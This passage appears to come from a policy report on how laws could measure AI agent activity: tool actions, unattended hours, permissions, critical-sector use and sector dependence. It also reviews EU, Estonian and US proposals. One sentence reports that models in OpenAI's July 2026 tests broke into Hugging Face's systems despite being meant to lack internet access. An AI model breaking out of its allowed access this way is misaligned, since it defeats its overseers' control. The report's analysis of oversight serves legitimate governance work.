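User counts and revenue can classify the same company very differently, as they do with Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025. If California's law had been in force a year earlier, Anthropic would have been below the revenue threshold throughout 2025, assuming that neither Amazon nor Google, which both own stakes, controlled it.

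Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 and had more than 300,000 business customers worldwide by September. A count of business users would probably have put the company over the EU's threshold many months before it met California's revenue test. Anthropic (2025) reported annualised revenue of about $1 billion at the start of the year and over $5 billion in August, but California's test would still have used the company's 2024 revenue of $386 million. The company would have moved into the large tier on 1 January 2026, when people had been using Claude Code for about ten months.

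## Measures of agent activity that a law could use

A law could measure what agents do and what they can access, instead of counting customers or dollars. It could use the number of actions agents take through tools, the hours they run unattended, the permissions they hold, their use in critical sectors, or the share of a sector that depends on one model. The EU, California and New York set no threshold for any of these.

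### Actions taken through tools

The basic record would be a log with one line per tool call, showing the time, the agent, the tool and the result. A developer can log the calls that pass through its own API, as Anthropic did for its study of nearly a million tool calls. The company that runs the agent can also log what happened in its own systems afterwards.

The number of actions agents take tracks everyday errors much better than the number of users does, but it does not reflect how serious an error is. For example, a thousand harmless database searches count for more than one command that deletes the database.

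The number of logged calls also depends on how the agent works. If an agent emails 10,000 customers one at a time, the log shows 10,000 calls, but if it writes a short program to send all the messages, the log may show only two. A firm close to a threshold could tell its agents to write programs to stay below it. Counting emails sent, payments made and files deleted would prevent this, but email services, banks and storage companies hold those figures, and they often can't tell an agent from a person.

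Storing the log costs little. If a firm's 500 agents each take 400 actions a day and each action adds a 2-kilobyte line, a year's log takes up 146 gigabytes, which costs about $3 a month to store at a monthly rate of $0.02 per gigabyte. Keeping the full text of every request, at the average length that Borri and colleagues found on OpenRouter, would take about 14,000 gigabytes and cost about $280 a month. A small firm would spend far more on staff time to set up, protect and check the log.

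### Hours of unattended running

The company running an agent could record how long the agent works between human inputs. This shows how long a mistake can continue before anyone has a chance to stop it. The measure also applies when a developer uses agents internally and has no customers to count.

Hours, however, are a poor measure of how much work an agent does. An agent that takes six actions a minute takes 2,880 in an eight-hour night, and one ten times as fast takes 28,800. As models get faster, agents will be able to do more damage in the same number of hours.

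The law would also have to choose between measuring total hours and measuring the longest single run. A hundred agents that each run for one hour have the same total as one agent that runs for a hundred hours, but only the hundred-hour agent has gone four days without a check.

Companies could easily evade a limit on how long an agent runs without human input. If an employee clicks "approve" every ten minutes without reading anything, no run lasts longer than ten minutes. A log of approvals, on the other hand, would likely understate oversight by experienced users of Anthropic's Claude Code, who approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt the agent more often.

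### Permissions

Permissions determine whether an agent can make payments, change code or read personal data. The company that deploys the agent usually sets them in its access-control software, so it can report them before the agent starts work.

Agents' permissions are the best available guide to how much damage a failure could do, and some permissions limit that damage. If 10,000 agents may each spend up to €500 a day without approval, their authorised payments cannot exceed €5 million a day.

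But an agent's formal permissions can understate what it can do. An agent that can read someone's email can often reset their passwords and get into other accounts. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, the models were not supposed to have internet access, yet they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

A firm could also divide permissions among several agents so that none looks powerful. One agent might read invoices, another approve them and a third pay them. To see the combined risk, a regulator would need to know which agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier and logging the messages that agents pass to each other. Such records would let an investigator connect the three agents, but few small firms would already be keeping them.

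### Use in critical sectors

Hospitals, banks and power companies could report which models their agents use and for what. The user count proposed by Röttger and colleagues leaves out this information. Regulators would know whom to ask, because the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity already requires member states to list essential and important organisations in such sectors.

Measuring agents' use in critical sectors accounts for the severity of failures, including harm to people who never use the model, such as patients and loan applicants. It is difficult to decide which uses should count. An agent that writes a hospital's newsletter works in a critical sector but is much less dangerous than one that orders the hospital's medicines.

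The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems suggest which agent activity a law could count. Under the draft, a system that points a person to relevant data may be doing only preparatory work, while one that makes a specific recommendation has a "decisive role", according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Counting recommendations makes sense because people often follow them, as the data analysts did in the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues.

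The reports should come from the organisations that use the agents, not from developers. A developer could ban hospital use in its terms of service and then report no hospital use, even if hospital staff used the agent anyway. Developers have a reason to add such a ban, because the draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses.

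### Dependence of a sector on one model

To measure the danger of a shared failure, a regulator could ask every firm in a sector which models its important work depends on and how quickly it could replace them. The regulator could then calculate each model's share of the sector.

A model's share depends on whether the law counts the companies that use it or the activity they handle. Suppose a country has 100 payment companies, and the five largest handle 80% of all payments. If only those five use a model, its share is 5% of the companies but 80% of the payments. The share of payments is more useful because it shows how much would stop if the model failed.

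The EU already does something similar in finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors use the registers to find suppliers that many firms rely on and could not easily replace. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

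However, contracts do not always show which model a company uses. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon may list Amazon as the supplier, and a bank that buys accounting software may not know which model runs inside it. Two products with different names may also be built on the same open-weight model. Even accurate answers go out of date quickly, because a software company can switch models between yearly reports.

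### The measures compared

| | Does it follow harm? | Is it known in time? | Can a regulator check it? | What does it cost small firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User count** | Well for gradual effects on opinion, poorly for agents | Usually only after release | Yes, if all hosts use the same method | Little, since most hosts already have the figures |
| **Revenue** | Weakly | Yes, but up to a year late for new companies | Yes, from audited accounts | Almost nothing |
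| **Tool actions** | Well for everyday errors, but not for their severity | Only after use begins, then daily | Only with an agreed definition of an action | Little for storage, more for staff time |
| **Unattended hours** | Roughly | Only after use begins | With difficulty, since approvals may be empty | A moderate amount |
| **Permissions** | Well for severity | Yes, before the agent starts | Yes for the settings, less so for what the agent can really do | Little with a few agents, more with many |
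| **Critical-sector use** | Well for severity and for harm to outsiders | Yes, if organisations report before use | Yes, through existing sector regulators | Nothing for most, more for suppliers to hospitals or banks |
| **Sector dependence** | Well for shared failures | Slowly, from periodic reports | Yes, if every large firm reports | Little, if small firms are exempt |

User counts and revenue do poorly on the first question but well on the other three. Companies already calculate revenue, accountants know how to audit it, and a start-up can tell in minutes whether it is near $500 million. A measure of agent activity would need new definitions and new records, and regulators would need staff who can read them.

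Permissions and critical-sector use are the most promising of the new measures, because a regulator can learn about both before harm occurs. Sector dependence is the only one that directly addresses shared failures. None of the five would help much to identify a dangerous user, who may need only a few actions and no unusual permissions to cause harm.

### What EU law already allows

The European Commission can already consider some of these factors when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Point (e) of Annex XIII to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers benchmarks and evaluations of a model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". It contains no figures, so no number of tools creates a presumption.

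The wording fits test results better than records of use because it concerns the model's own autonomy and tools. Customers often decide which tools to connect and how closely to supervise the agent. The Commission could argue that a model "has access to" every tool that its customers commonly connect, but it would have a stronger legal basis if it used its power to amend the annex to add a criterion for actual use.

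The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that autonomy or tool use could be decisive, and for this it cites only point (e), not the criteria on users. But it calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary and notes that the law does not define "AI agent".

The Commission could also collect activity data without a new law, at least case by case. Its powers to request information and access models would let it ask a provider how many tool calls a model makes and how often a person is involved. Wilson Sonsini says it can also require a provider to reduce a risk.

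The final code of practice goes further than the annex. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists 13 "affordances" and other possible sources of systemic risk, which concern a model's set-up and surroundings. They include:

- access to tools, other AI systems, computing power or physical systems such as critical infrastructure
- the level of human oversight
- the number of business users and end-users
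- interactions with other AI systems

The code counts people who use a model inside another company's product, which Annex XIII does not clearly do, but it sets no threshold for any item on the list. It treats a link to high-impact capabilities as an essential feature of systemic risk and reach as only a contributing feature, which supports the narrower reading of the Act.

The list sets out what providers of models already classified as posing systemic risk should consider when they look for risks. A provider that follows the code should therefore examine how customers' agents use tools and how closely people supervise those agents, even though it doesn't have to report a total. The list does not bring any new models under the rules, because the chapter applies only to models that already have this classification.

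In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue for moving EU oversight towards the software that coordinates agents. Several of the measures above are easier to record there than at the model's developer, because that software assigns the agents' tasks, tools and permissions.

Other parts of the AI Act identify some agents without measuring what they do. Mayer Brown explains that, under guidelines the Commission adopted in July 2026, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The Act also has a register of high-risk systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that the register leaves out agents with other uses, which are probably the majority. An entry in the register also does not show whether an agent behaves as its provider described.

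### Proposals to register agents and record what they do

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) examines three tools that later proposals also use: an identifier that shows which agent is involved, real-time monitoring that flags problems as they happen, and activity logs for later investigation. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that, unlike human agents, AI agents can produce detailed records of their work automatically.

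Hadfield (2026) proposes registration systems for frontier models and for autonomous agents, with the latter also identifying each agent. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, describes a voluntary register with three levels. The lowest gives an agent a unique identifier. The second offers legal protections in return for recording details such as the agent's function, the party responsible for it, its access to data and its degree of autonomy. At the highest level, the agent's backers also post a bond that could pay for damage. Werbach expects the records to help insurers price agents' risks, which would give companies a reason to join without a government order.

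Such a register would record two of the measures in the table, permissions and a form of autonomy, but not how much an agent does. It could also miss the riskiest agents, whose owners have the least reason to register them voluntarily.

#### Estonia

Estonia's government has drafted a plan for an "agent code", linked to a person in a shared register, so that authorities can check on whose behalf an agent acts. The first version let people and companies register several agents each. The government has since limited registration to one agent per person and excluded companies, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The register would therefore be a count of people who use agents, with the same weaknesses as other user counts.

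Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, called the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registering an agent does not make it secure unless it also has a strong way to prove its identity and sign documents. No ministry approved the draft by the October deadline.

#### Two bills in the US Congress

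Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. It covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms and would require the agents' providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission. *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft from his office, would require a user's permission to an agent to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and would require the agent to keep real-time records of its actions.

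The draft uses both a user count and an activity threshold. A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. A large platform may set limits on how often and how heavily an agent uses it, and charge a fee for use above them. But the activity threshold only helps the platform recover its costs, and the records of actions go to users who ask for them, not routinely to the regulator.

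Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not cover agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. Such an agent could avoid the platform's count of agent requests by not using the special interface. The bill also does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House introduced in September, concerns agents inside organisations. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built them and revoking their access, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office. The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most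 organisations, but that federal agencies and contractors would have to build them into their use of agents.

Neither bill would make a developer's safety duties depend on how much its agents do. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also focuses on the organisations that run agents. Its October 2025 guidance calls on them to keep a register of trusted agents and check each agent's credentials, according to *AI Identity* (2026).

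### Objections and replies

#### Confidentiality

Logs of what agents do can reveal trade secrets, medical records and private messages. A law could require agents to be identifiable but limit what they disclose. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that an agent show a credential when it makes a deal. The other party would not normally learn whom the agent works for, but investigators could find out later if they needed to. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu suggest in AI Frontiers that a neutral third party could hold sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after an agent has caused harm.

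These are good answers for investigating a particular incident, though a third party that holds many companies' secrets would be an attractive target for hackers. Applying a threshold takes much less information. A firm could report that its agents made 3 million payments in a month without naming the recipients, and a regulator could audit a sample of the records.

#### No agreed definition of an action

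If companies defined an action differently, their reported figures could not be compared. The Commission had this problem with user numbers under the Digital Services Act, even though it was clear that a user was a person. No proposal described above solves it for actions in general. A law could avoid the problem by counting a few specific events, such as payments, changes to live software and transfers of personal data. That would leave out many harmful actions, but companies and auditors already know how to count payments.

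#### Agents on private computers

When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no developer or cloud company is in a position to report the agent's activity. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes getting information from the companies that supply computing power or the tools and services that agents use. *How to Count AIs* proposes that agents that take economically significant actions be required to register, and that businesses dealing with them be required to check their credentials, much as banks check their customers' identities. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

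This should work fairly well for purchases and bank transfers, where an agent needs another party's cooperation. It would do little about an agent that poses as a person, breaks into a system or works only with files on its owner's computer. The draft AI AGENT Act would regulate private operators directly by requiring even people who run an agent for themselves to register before it can use a platform's interface. Criminals would ignore this rule, so the paperwork would fall on hobbyists.
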